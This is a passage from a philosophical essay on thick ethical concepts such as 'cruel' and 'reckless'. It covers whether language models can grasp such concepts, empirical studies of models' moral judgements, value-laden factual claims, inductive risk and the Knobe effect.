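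He did not mean that reflection shows the old judgements to be false. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* compares them to the judgement, made before 1969, that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that people knew this, but we cannot truly make the same judgement now, because we no longer occupy their point of view in time. Similarly, people who have left an ethical outlook may see that its judgements were knowledge without being able to make them any more.

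People cannot go back to 1968, but it is less obvious why they could not go back to an old way of thinking. The essay suggests that a concept may depend on a belief that turns out to be false. If people draw a social distinction because they think it matches a genetic one, and then learn that the genetic difference does not exist, they can hardly keep drawing the social distinction with confidence. Even so, the essay expresses scepticism about this part of Williams's view and defends him only partially.

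The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the simpler objection that people who reject an outlook may keep its concepts. They can give a concept a new point, such as criticism instead of praise, or stop using it without forgetting how. A man who has left a strict religious family may know exactly which dresses his aunts would call immodest, and can probably judge this better than an anthropologist could.

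It is hard to say what knowledge someone loses when he stops using the word "immodest." If people use the word to condemn only by custom, he still knows that a certain dress is immodest and just doesn't want to say so. If the word's meaning includes the claim that the dress is bad in some way, he now thinks that claim was false, so he must conclude that he never had the knowledge. Williams could escape this dilemma if the traditional concept evaluates the dress without implying that it is good or bad, so it matters that Williams's imaginary society has no thin concepts. But anyone who thinks, as Elstein and Hurka do, that thick concepts contain thin ones will deny that such a society is possible.

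Kirchin finds Williams too pessimistic for another reason. People who compare their concepts with another society's may conclude, after some unsettling thought, that their own are at least as good, and become more confident in them.

The man with the strict aunts shows that someone can apply an outlook's words without sharing the outlook. But he understands the outlook because he grew up in it, so his case isn't evidence against McDowell's premise. An anthropologist's case isn't evidence against it either, because she already cares about things like pain and disgrace and cannot stop caring to test the premise.

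### Machines as outsiders

Computers look like better test subjects. In 1998 Dancy suggested that neural networks show how someone could master a shapeless concept. These programs learn to classify things from examples rather than from a rule. They seemed to suit Dancy's particularism, which plays down the role of principles in moral thinking.

Marcello Guarini examined the suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He built simple recurrent networks, which take in a case piece by piece and retain some information about the earlier pieces, and had them classify moral cases. He used the results to question whether networks support Dancy. Much of his argument depends on whether there are "surveyable" standards, meaning standards of limited length and complexity.

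Most philosophers accept that acts that differ in cruelty must also differ in some neutral respect. If they are right, some function leads from complete neutral descriptions of acts to the right verdicts about cruelty, and a network that classified acts well would have learned something close to it. But the function might be far too long for anyone to take in. The network's success would count against McDowell's claim that nobody could learn the word from neutral descriptions, but it would not settle whether the network had found a real similarity among cruel acts or only an enormous list of conditions.

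Guarini's networks were small models built for one task. A large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of a text, can apply "cruel" sensibly to many cases, including some that nobody has described before. This ability has at least three possible explanations.

- Cruel acts share a descriptive pattern after all, and the model has found it.
- The model has absorbed the evaluative point of the word from human writing. People who write about cruelty also describe how victims felt, make excuses, and argue about whether the excuses are any good.
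- The model imitates how people use the word. Most new cases resemble old ones closely enough for this to work, but the model will fail on cases that do not.

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) defend something like the view that models absorb the point of thick words. On their theory, a concept consists of links through which one experience signifies another. A child learns what fairness is by linking it to effort, reward and rules of behaviour, and a model acquires comparable links between pieces of text during training. They conclude that a model grasps morality "in concept" even before its developers train it to behave well.

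A model that merely imitated usage would have such links too, so they do not rule out imitation. Pock and colleagues also imagine a model whose answer is that there is nothing wrong with "helping a friend spread fake news". They suggest that, before correcting the model, we might take its answer as a sign of a moral outlook that exists in society. That may sometimes be right, but if we could explain every strange verdict this way, no answer from a model would count as a failure to grasp what cruelty is.

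### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test for a descriptive pattern only by controlling what the system learns from. They could train it on accounts of what people did and why, with all evaluative words and signs of others' reactions removed, and each account labelled only "cruel" or "not cruel". If the system then judged new kinds of cases as well as people do, that would be strong evidence against McDowell's premise. An ordinary language model cannot provide this evidence, however well it performs, because its training text is full of the expressions of admiration and disgust that McDowell's outsider has to do without.

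Researchers could test whether a model has absorbed the point of a word or only imitates its use by inventing a word and asking about unfamiliar cases. Suppose they tell a model that some villagers condemn certain acts as "vorn", and every example they give involves throwing away grain at a funeral. In one version of the test they explain that the villagers fear insulting the dead, and in another that the villagers fear hunger before the harvest. Then they ask whether it is vorn to scatter good grain at a wedding, and whether it is vorn to mock a dead man's songs. A model that only matched new cases to the examples would give the same answers in both versions. A model that could use the point of the word would be more likely to call the mockery vorn in the first version and the scattering vorn in the second.

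Even if a sceptic still said that the model was imitating the way people follow explanations, it would be hard to say what else it needed to apply the word if the imitation kept working however strange the cases became.

Predicting what people will call cruel is also different from knowing what is cruel. For generations, many teachers caned children and did not think it cruel. A perfect predictor would have predicted that they would not call it cruel. Someone who understood the point of the word might have noticed that these teachers' objections to beating animals also applied to caning. So if a model gave a verdict that departed from common usage, and people came to accept it after considering the reasons for it, that would be good evidence that the model had grasped the point of the word.

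The same difference matters to the daughter. A good predictor is all she needs to find out whether her father's relatives will call the letter cruel, but it may not be enough to find out whether they would be right.

### What experiments have found

Most tests of moral competence in language models cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or online workers. Almost all used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant details. The survey found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to work out which details were morally relevant.

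A scenario's wording alone can highlight what matters. A writer who says that a man "stole" a drug or "lied" to his wife has already done part of the classifying, and a model may need only the information that people disapprove of stealing and lying. Some evidence suggests that older models relied on wording in this way. In 2022, Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording the cases without changing their moral content.

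Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared scenarios of the usual kind with harder ones. They first collected answers to 12 short scenarios from earlier research from six language models and 22 members of the public. The models and people said which features of the case mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what the person in the scenario should do, and what else it would help to know. Then 590 judges compared the answers in pairs on each point. No model did significantly worse than the people on any point, and four did significantly better at finding the morally relevant features.

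For the harder test, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories, removing morally loaded language and including irrelevant details. A sailor's message in this style might mention the colour of his hull, his sister's wedding and a life raft last serviced nine years ago, with no hint that the raft is the detail that matters. The researchers recruited new participants and 586 new judges, and added answers from professional philosophers.

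The table shows the chance that a judge would prefer a model's answer to the human one for how well it finds the relevant features, based on the researchers' statistical estimates. A dash means no significant difference.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
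| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. But no model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features it had found or at drawing a conclusion from them.

We would expect roughly this drop if some models had been relying on loaded words or on scenarios they had seen in training. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show whether the new material, the neutral wording or the irrelevant details caused it. Judges may also have reacted to style. In both tests the researchers compared the best of several human answers to each scenario with each model's first answer. This put the models at a disadvantage, but it cannot easily explain why they did worse on one set of scenarios than on the other. The philosophers did no better than the public on any question, which may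 mean that training in ethics does not help with such cases, or that the judges could not tell when it did.

The experiments also did not test thick words directly. A model could overlook the life raft and still apply "reckless" correctly once someone had pointed the raft out. Even on the new scenarios, three of the six models found what mattered about as well as people did. The 2026 version of *Discerning What Matters* reports the same reversal, but all six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. These results are therefore good evidence that the usual tests overstate models' abilities, but weak evidence about what current models can do.

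### Do machines lack the right form of life?

Some philosophers would say that no such test could show that a machine has grasped a moral concept. Their argument draws on Wittgenstein, who used "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. Williams discussed the idea that someone might have to share a concept's evaluative interest to pick it up. He called this "basically a Wittgensteinian idea" and said he first heard it from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in a seminar in the 1950s.

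A child learns "cruel" among people who flinch, comfort and scold, and she has been hurt and has felt sorry for hurting others. No list of examples can determine how she should use the word in a new case. She applies it as other people do because she finds much the same things painful or shocking. A machine has only text written by people with such experiences, so its agreement with them so far gives us no reason to expect it to agree with them about new cases.

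If this argument rests on the point that past examples never settle future use, it proves too much, because the same is true of "chair" and "gale". Language models use both words much as we do, though they have never sat in a chair or felt the wind. Blomberg reports that Gerald Lang raised a related problem for McDowell. McDowell's argument assumes that an outsider could be sure of mastering a word that has a matching neutral description, but if past use never settles future use, the outsider could not be sure of mastering even that word.

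So the defender has to explain why moral words are special. Perhaps recognising cruelty requires knowing what it is like to suffer, although people often judge well about kinds of suffering they have never experienced. A man without children can tell that a remark to a bereaved mother is cruel, because he has heard and read what such a loss is like. He can also draw on his own griefs, though, and a machine may have none.

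We could test whether lacking a human form of life makes a machine worse at applying the word "cruel" by giving it unfamiliar cases. If its uses of the word still matched those of thoughtful people in cases quite unlike any in its training, this lack might still mean that it does not care about cruelty, or even that it does not mean by "cruel" what we mean. But the lack would no longer be a good reason to expect the machine to misapply the word.

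## How far does evaluation reach into judgements that sound factual?

The correction rule assumes that an assistant can state the facts without bringing in values. This can fail when the meaning of a factual-sounding word depends partly on an evaluation. Suppose the sailor asks whether it is safe to sleep for two hours at a time in the North Sea. The assistant can estimate his chance of hitting a ship while asleep, but calling the plan "safe" means judging that chance low enough to accept. This is conceptual dependence, because answering his question requires judging which risks are acceptable.

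The assumption can also fail because an evaluation distorts the answer to a purely factual question. If an assistant disapproved of the crossing and so put the chance of a collision at one in twenty when the evidence pointed to one in two hundred, its answer would be wrong because of bias.

Putnam held that description itself depends on evaluation, and only conceptual dependence could support this view. If a frightened witness remembers a mugger as taller than he was, she has made an ordinary mistake about his height, which doesn't show that the concept of height is partly evaluative. To call her judgement biased, we need a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on her fear. So evidence that values often distort factual judgements would show that people find it hard to keep the two apart, but not that the facts depend on the values.

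### Claims about health and well-being

"Long commutes lower people's well-being" sounds like an ordinary finding, but to test it researchers have to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others assess good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice can change the result. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

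In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgement. Putnam's examples from physics drew the complaint that they involve only values that nobody found suspicious. That complaint does not apply to mixed claims, because epistemic values such as simplicity do not make a claim mixed.

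Another of her examples is "Living in East Saint Louis harms health." The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so by that definition every claim about health is also a claim about well-being. In the 3:16 AM interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she adds livability and sustainability to the list.

In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel argued that scientists could keep such values out of their results. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal specifies. Alexandrova turns this distinction into a method for rewriting mixed claims as conditionals. A researcher who says "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it" makes no claim about what is actually good for anyone.

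She replies that researchers still have to choose which conditionals to investigate. They cannot just adopt their community's idea of well-being, because its members disagree. They cannot study every idea either, since some traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers or voters would not be enough, because value judgements keep coming up during the research. Someone who measures "authentic" happiness, for instance, needs an account of authenticity. Leaving the choice to others would also waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know how living in institutions affected orphans.

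These are good reasons for scientists to go on making mixed claims, but they do not show that Nagel's conditionals contain a hidden evaluation. Once researchers have settled on a questionnaire, whether commuters score lower on it is a plain matter of fact. But a woman deciding whether to take a job two hours from home wants to know whether the commute would be bad for her. She can use the scores to answer that question only if the questionnaire measures something worth having.

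Sometimes this makes no practical difference. Alexandrova advises scientists to check whether a claim holds on all the main accounts of well-being. If long commutes make people gloomier, less satisfied and lonelier, we can warn the woman about them without settling what well-being is. Many claims about health are like this, since people with very different ideas of a good life agree that pneumonia is bad for them. Where the accounts differ, as they do about income, she wants scientists to state their assumptions and let the public, including the people affected, help choose which to use.

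Mixed claims are a problem for anyone who wants to classify every sentence as either factual or evaluative. They do not show that the value judgements in them can be true or false, and Alexandrova deliberately leaves that question open.

### Intelligence tests and benchmarks

"Intelligent" can also sound like a plain description, especially when a number comes with it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept, because calling people intelligent both praises them and describes what they can do. They think the choice of which abilities count as intelligence depends on which abilities people value.

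Some researchers have hoped to use statistics to decide what counts as intelligence. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single factor, g, to account for this. Researchers calculate g from the correlations between test scores, so it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that g covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study narrower families of abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how many there are. They also justify measuring g by pointing out that it predicts health, school results and success at work, which are outcomes people care about.

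Machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, raise the same problem. SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, averages a model's results on eight tasks into one score, intended as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. A later benchmark, HELM, includes a test of whether models can detect toxic language, and the HELM paper states explicitly that social priorities guided the choice of tasks.

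The weight given to each task can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90 for programming and 60 for spotting abusive messages, while model B scores 70 and 85. B has the higher average, 77.5 to 75, if both tasks count equally, but A leads 80 to 75 if programming counts double.

The four original scores are facts however anyone weights them, and so is each average. The evaluation comes in when somebody calls the winner the more intelligent model.

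Some of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's other arguments are not about the meaning of "intelligence". They point out, for example, that a popular benchmark draws money and researchers towards the kinds of model that already do well on it. Here values affect what people study. Alexandrova separates this influence from mixed claims, because people can choose a topic for moral reasons and then investigate it in neutral terms.

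### How much evidence is enough?

Even when a hypothesis is wholly descriptive, values may affect whether a scientist should accept it. Richard Rudner argued this in 1953, and Heather Douglas has more recently revived his argument, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we should want more evidence before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

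A simple model makes the idea exact. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pr*, which means when

> *p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

Suppose a sailor is deciding whether to accept the hypothesis that there will be no gale on Friday. If being caught in a gale and staying in harbour unnecessarily would be equally bad, the sailor needs the hypothesis to be more than 50 per cent probable. If being caught in a gale would be 99 times as bad, the sailor needs it to be more than 99 per cent probable.

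The standard reply, which Richard Jeffrey gave in 1956, is that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the chance of a gale is 10 per cent and leave the decision to the people it affects. This also avoids a problem for Rudner, since the same forecast may serve a man in a small boat and the captain of a large ferry, and no single threshold for accepting it suits both.

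Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can say that being 90 per cent confident of something is not the same as accepting a further hypothesis about one's confidence.

Douglas's stronger answer is that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate any probability. She discusses studies in which pathologists examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Dioxin will look more dangerous if they count the doubtful slides as tumours than if they leave them out. They could report every doubtful slide, but a large study involves too many such choices to account for them all in the final figure. So reporting probabilities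 reduces the influence of values but does not always remove it.

Values can affect how much evidence a claim needs (inductive risk) without affecting what it means (conceptual dependence). "There will be no gale on Friday" means the same to a sailor and a ferry captain, although they need different amounts of evidence before relying on it. Conversely, as Alexandrova points out, mixed claims would remain value-laden even if moral considerations had no effect on how much evidence scientists required.

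Wanting more evidence when more is at stake isn't bias either, though it would be bias to think a gale more likely because it would do more harm. An assistant can usually follow Jeffrey's advice and tell the sailor the odds of a gale. If it says only that Friday looks fine, it has decided for him how much risk is acceptable.

### Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

A daughter knows that her letter will hurt her father, but she isn't trying to hurt him. Whether she hurts him intentionally sounds like a question about her state of mind, and hardly anyone would call "intentionally" a thick word. Yet people's use of the word seems to depend on whether they think the result is good or bad.

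Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both stories, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. Either way, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

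Most people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but few said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers up a hill, either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it, without caring what happens to them. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports an even larger difference in a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany who were given the chairman stories.

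| Story | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, New York | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, New York | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% |

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who assigned more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

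Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that the concept depends on values or that moral judgements bias how people apply it. Knobe thinks that moral considerations are part of how the concept works. He and Dean Pettit later suggested that people compare someone's attitude with the attitude they expect of him. We expect people to be reluctant to harm the environment, so a chairman who doesn't care is more willing than he should be. We also expect people to want to help it, so the same indifference falls short of what we expect. On this account, "intentionally" applies relative to a standard, as "tall" does, but the standard comes from an evaluation. The concept would then depend on values, although nobody had thought of it as thick.

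Others think the people in these experiments are making a mistake. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues mention Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer as examples. Perhaps people are so keen to blame the chairman that they misjudge his state of mind. If so, the effect is a bias, and the concept of intentional action is as descriptive as it seemed.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offer a third explanation, which *Explaining the Knobe effect* describes as pragmatic. On their account, people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because denying it would seem to excuse him. Knobe notes that they do not dispute his claim about how people ordinarily talk. If they are right, the evaluation comes from how people use the word "intentionally", as it does in Väyrynen's account of "lewd".

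The percentages cannot settle the dispute, because all three explanations predict them. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the strength of the effect varies with gender, migration background and whether someone is a manager, and they conclude that there is almost certainly no single explanation. But a single process could produce the same variation if it were stronger in some people than in others.

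It would help to know what people say after reading both stories and thinking about the difference. If they withdrew one of their answers, that would suggest bias. If they stood by both, pointing out that one chairman ignored a good reason to stop while the other had no such reason, that would favour Knobe's view. An assistant could not then tell the daughter whether she was hurting her father intentionally without judging what she owed him. It could still ask whether she foresaw the hurt and whether she was trying to cause it.

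### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

Language models provide a clearer case of bias. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether a model's moral judgement of an act affects its judgements of grammar and price. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each, with anywhere from no grammatical errors to four or more. Morality and grammar therefore varied independently across the 68 sentences. One group of people rated the acts from very wrong to very virtuous, another rated the grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (*r* = .05).

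In Qwen2.5 7B, a small model whose weights are public, the correlation was .46. For grammar, the model gave −3.77 out of 10 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. People gave the correct versions of both sentences 8.22. Bad grammar, however, hardly affected the model's moral ratings.

To test judgements of price, the researchers put an object in the background of each act, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist or a clock near someone selling fake cancer drugs. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the objects' worth correlated at .73 with its moral ratings of the acts, but at only .30 with actual prices on a logarithmic scale. Some closed models also showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 nano (.46) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (.28).

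The price result matters more for the correction rule because what a watch sells for is a fact. Grammatical correctness is arguably a kind of value, and Cho and colleagues treat it as one, so the grammar result shows one evaluation affecting another.

Despite the title, this is not entanglement in Putnam's sense. A clock's price doesn't depend on who is standing next to it, and we can call the models' answers wrong only because "price" has no moral content. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, the grammar effect fell to .16 or less in all eleven models that had shown it, and the price effect remained significant in only four of nineteen. If moral goodness had been part of the meaning of "grammatical" as the models used it, we would not expect a little reasoning to weaken the effect so much.

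The researchers also looked for the cause inside three of the open models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 48 descriptions of good acts and for 48 descriptions of bad ones, and took the difference as the model's "moral direction". They then changed the activations along that direction while the model rated grammar or prices. If *x* is an activation and *d* the moral direction, scaled to length one, the change is

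> *x*′ = *x* − *α*(*d* · *x*)*d*.

Setting *α* = 1 removes the moral component, and setting *α* = 2 reverses it. Removal did not work reliably, so the reported results come from reversal. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings became less accurate, as one would expect, but its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to as much as .55, depending on which layer the researchers changed. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change.

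This is good evidence that the moral direction influences the other ratings. It is weaker evidence that the ratings would improve if a model ignored morality, because the researchers reversed the moral component rather than removing it.

The strongest models in the study showed almost no effect. The grammar ratings of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 correlated with people's moral ratings at .07, .09 and .06, about as weakly as people's own grammar ratings did. The models' price ratings were almost unrelated to morality. Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion may persist inside the models, because OpenAI and Google's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, still show it. But those are separate models, so this is only weak evidence about how the chatbots work.

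The study also doesn't show whether a model's disapproval affects its judgement of the facts that people argue about when they use thick words. Researchers could test this by giving a model the sailor's boat, route and forecast, changing only his reason for going, and asking for the odds of a capsize. If the model gave a higher chance of capsizing for a man running away from his debts than for one raising money for a hospital, it would be biased about the kind of fact that the correction rule relies on it to correct.

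## When someone misapplies "reckless" or "cruel", what kind of mistake is it?

Suppose the sailor's friends are right that his crossing is reckless, and he denies it. He might be wrong about conditions at sea, about what "reckless" means, or about what is worth dying for, and each mistake would need a different sort of correction. *Directly Plausible Principles* divides moral disagreements in general in a similar way. Some depend on facts, such as how much danger a war poses to civilians, and others remain even when people agree on every merely descriptive feature of the case. People can misapply thick words in at least five ways.

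| What has gone wrong | The sailor's version | What would correct it | Must his values change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief about the situation | He thinks January gales are rare | A pilot chart | No |
| A misunderstanding of the word | He thinks nothing carefully planned can be reckless | Examples of careful plans that are plainly reckless | No |
| An overlooked feature that he would count as relevant | He forgot that a lifeboat crew might have to rescue him | A reminder | No |
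| A different weighing of the same features | He thinks the crossing is worth a 2% chance of drowning | An argument about what it is worth, if anything would | Usually |
| Rejection of the concept | He thinks "reckless" is a word for keeping people timid | A reason to care about what the word picks out | Usually |

Weighing things differently or rejecting a concept may not be a mistake. In practice, it can be hard to tell which of the five has happened.

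### Confusion or disagreement?

One example should be enough to correct a man who thinks that careful planning rules out recklessness, such as someone who spends months preparing to ride a motorcycle blindfolded down a motorway. The daughter may be making a similar mistake when she says that her letter is "honest, not cruel". If she thinks true statements cannot be cruel, we could ask her about a visitor who tells a dying man, accurately, that none of his old colleagues has asked after him. She will probably agree that this was cruel. She then needs another defence of the letter, but she need not care more about pain or less about honesty than she did before.

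Other cases are less clear. Elstein and Hurka imagine a utilitarian who says that a just distribution is whichever produces the most happiness. Some people would call this a rival theory of justice, while others would say the utilitarian has stopped talking about justice. Elstein and Hurka think there is no settled answer, because the concept's boundaries are vague at that point.

Suppose a sailor says that nobody is reckless if he risks only his own life. He may think that the word means "careless of other people", or he may know what his friends mean by it and believe that a man's life is his own to risk. To find out which, we could ask him which voyages his friends would call reckless. If he gets even the unfamiliar cases right, he has probably not misunderstood the word.

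Thucydides wrote that during civil wars in Greek cities, people came to call reckless daring courage. *The Axiosis of Words* considers whether he meant that people changed the value they placed on such words, or that they described bad acts in flattering terms. Partisans who had come to admire recklessness had changed their values. But a partisan who still despised recklessness and called his own side's reckless raid brave was misdescribing the raid, and a friend could have corrected him by his own standards.

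The Greek word *tolma* can mean either courage or recklessness (Life & Letters, 2025). Two people using such a word could agree that the crossing showed *tolma* and still have to decide whether it was worth the risk.

Someone who rejects a concept often knows exactly when other people apply it, but the rejection may still rest on a false belief. If the sailor thinks that people call anything dangerous reckless, his friends can point out that nobody says it of the lifeboat crews who go out in the same gales. If he knows this and sees nothing wrong with throwing a life away, more information about how people use the word will not change his mind.

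The daughter probably wouldn't reject the word "cruel", since she uses it herself when she denies that her letter is cruel. But if her aunts call the letter undutiful, she might answer that she has no duty to a man like her father. She could accept that the letter is what her aunts mean by "undutiful" and still see no reason to change it.

### The crossing in numbers

A simple model shows when a factual correction will change the sailor's verdict. It borrows Elstein and Hurka's idea that the worth of the goal helps to decide whether a risky act is brave or foolhardy. All of the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the sailor dies, and let *t* be the highest chance of death that the worth of the trip justifies. The trip is reckless when

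> *p* > *t*.

Suppose competent speakers' thresholds for a trip like this run from 0.5% to 5%. If *p* is 0.1%, none of them will call the trip reckless, and if *p* is 20%, all of them will. If *p* is 2%, the verdict depends on *t*. Someone whose threshold is 1% will call the trip reckless, and someone whose threshold is 5% will not.

Now suppose that the sailor believes *p* is 0.1% when it is really 2%, and an assistant shows him the accident records. If his threshold is 1%, he will now call his own trip reckless, by a standard he held all along. If his threshold is 5%, he can accept the new figure just as readily and go on denying that the trip is reckless. In general, raising someone's estimate from *b* to *p* changes the verdict only when

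> *b* ≤ *t* < *p*.

Here that means anyone whose threshold is below 2%. The friends may also be wrong about *p*. A friend who thinks *p* is 20%, and whose threshold is 3%, should withdraw the word "reckless" on learning that *p* is 2%. But even when everyone has the right figure, a sailor whose threshold is 5% and a friend whose threshold is 1% will still disagree, and further evidence about *p* won't resolve their disagreement.

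The threshold also determines how precise the estimate has to be. If we know only that *p* lies between 1% and 4%, a sailor with a threshold of 5% needs no better estimate. For a sailor with a threshold of 2%, the verdict depends on where in that range *p* falls.

The threshold itself depends on how the good of the crossing compares with the badness of the sailor's death. Suppose we could measure both on one scale and call them *W* and *L*. The crossing is worth the risk as long as *W* is at least *pL*, so

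> *t* = *W* / *L*.

A 5% threshold means the crossing is worth a twentieth of what would be lost if he died, and a 1% threshold means it is worth a hundredth. People can disagree about *W* even when they know exactly what an act will achieve. Elstein and Hurka imagine a woman who sacrifices her career to protest against a wrong her company has done, knowing that the protest will change nothing. People who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves may call her courageous, and those who care only about results will call her foolhardy. A solo crossing that benefits nobody else could easily divide people in the same way.

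The sailor's threshold can change even when his values don't. Let *L* be 100, and suppose he puts *W* at 5, which gives a threshold of 5%. Then he remembers the lifeboat crew. He has always cared about the people who might have to rescue him, but he had left out the danger to them. He subtracts 4 for that danger, which leaves the crossing with a net worth of 1 and lowers his threshold to 1%. He now has to call the crossing reckless at a 2% chance of death.

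The model needs to be changed to account for needless risk. Suppose that in June the same crossing carries a 0.2% chance of death, and that going in January adds only 0.5 to its worth. The January trip, worth 5.5 in total, would justify its 2% risk if the only alternative were staying at home. But by not waiting, the sailor accepts an extra 1.8 percentage points of risk for a benefit that justifies only half a point. That seems reckless, so we should compare the trip with the best alternative, not just with staying at home. A sailor who had never thought of waiting until June could accept this correction, too, without changing his values.

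The dispute at 2% seems to be more than verbal, even though each side is applying its own standard. People who disagree about whether a jockey is tall usually stop once they realise one meant "for a jockey" and the other "for a man". But if the sailor said, "It isn't reckless by my standard," his friends would not think this settled anything, because they think his standard is too high.

The range from 0.5% to 5% describes how competent speakers use "reckless", and they could all be wrong about which risks are worth taking. So if someone denies that a trip with a 20% chance of death is reckless, we have good reason to suspect that he doesn't understand the word, but we have not yet shown that the trip is a bad idea.

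### The same method on the letter

Elstein and Hurka's account of nepotism offers a way to adapt the model to the letter. They imagine a parent who cares 20 times as much about her own child's happiness as about a stranger's. Someone who thinks the right ratio for a parent is 10 to 1 will call this nepotism, but someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 will not. Similarly, suppose the daughter gives her father's suffering a tenth of the weight she gives her own. A reader who thinks she owes it a fifth of that weight, even though he is estranged, will say she cares too little and the letter is cruel, but a reader who thinks she owes it only a twentieth will disagree.

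Many corrections work as they did in the crossing example. The daughter may imagine her father reading the letter alone, when he can no longer read and a nurse would have to read it to him. She may have forgotten that it will arrive on the anniversary of her mother's death. Learning the first fact or remembering the second could lead her to say that sending the letter as it stands would be cruel, without her having to care about him any more than she already does.

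The method fails when we try to say how much the letter will hurt the father. The sailor and his friends could agree on *p* before anyone asked whether the crossing was reckless, because they all knew what would count as his dying. The letter will make the father afraid of dying without his daughter, make him ashamed, and end his power to summon her by being ill. One reader may count all three as hurts. Another may think that a man who bullied his daughter ought to be ashamed, and that losing a power he should never have had does him no injury. The two would disagree even with a perfect record of his distress, because they differ about which parts of it count as hurts.

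Even the letter's wording can be hard to classify. If it includes the sentence "You taught me to manage without you," that might be a plain report or a taunt. Counting the taunts requires first deciding which sentences are taunts, and a reader's view of what parents and children owe each other will affect that decision.

*The Case of M and D in Context* (Jamieson 2020) discusses a similar problem in an example from the philosopher Alice Crary. A boss repeatedly and suggestively invites a female employee out for drinks, and she puts him off with light-hearted excuses. An investigator might take the lack of a firm refusal as evidence that she did not mind. Someone who appreciates how much power the boss has over her career will see the same excuses as evidence that she felt unable to refuse. Crary holds that people can recognise the pattern as sexual harassment only if they have some appreciation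 of the injustice of sexism.

That may be too strong. An investigator who cared nothing about sexism could still find out who decides on promotions and what happened to the last woman who complained. More plausibly, such an investigator would not think to ask. Concern about an injustice often leads people to look for facts that anyone could then check. But somebody still has to decide which of those facts matter, and in the daughter's case her readers disagree about that.

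The crossing has the same problem to a smaller degree. The model counts only the sailor's death and leaves out frostbite and the weeks his mother will spend worrying. We can ignore this because nearly everyone thinks drowning is by far the worst thing that could happen to him.

### Two explanations of the difference

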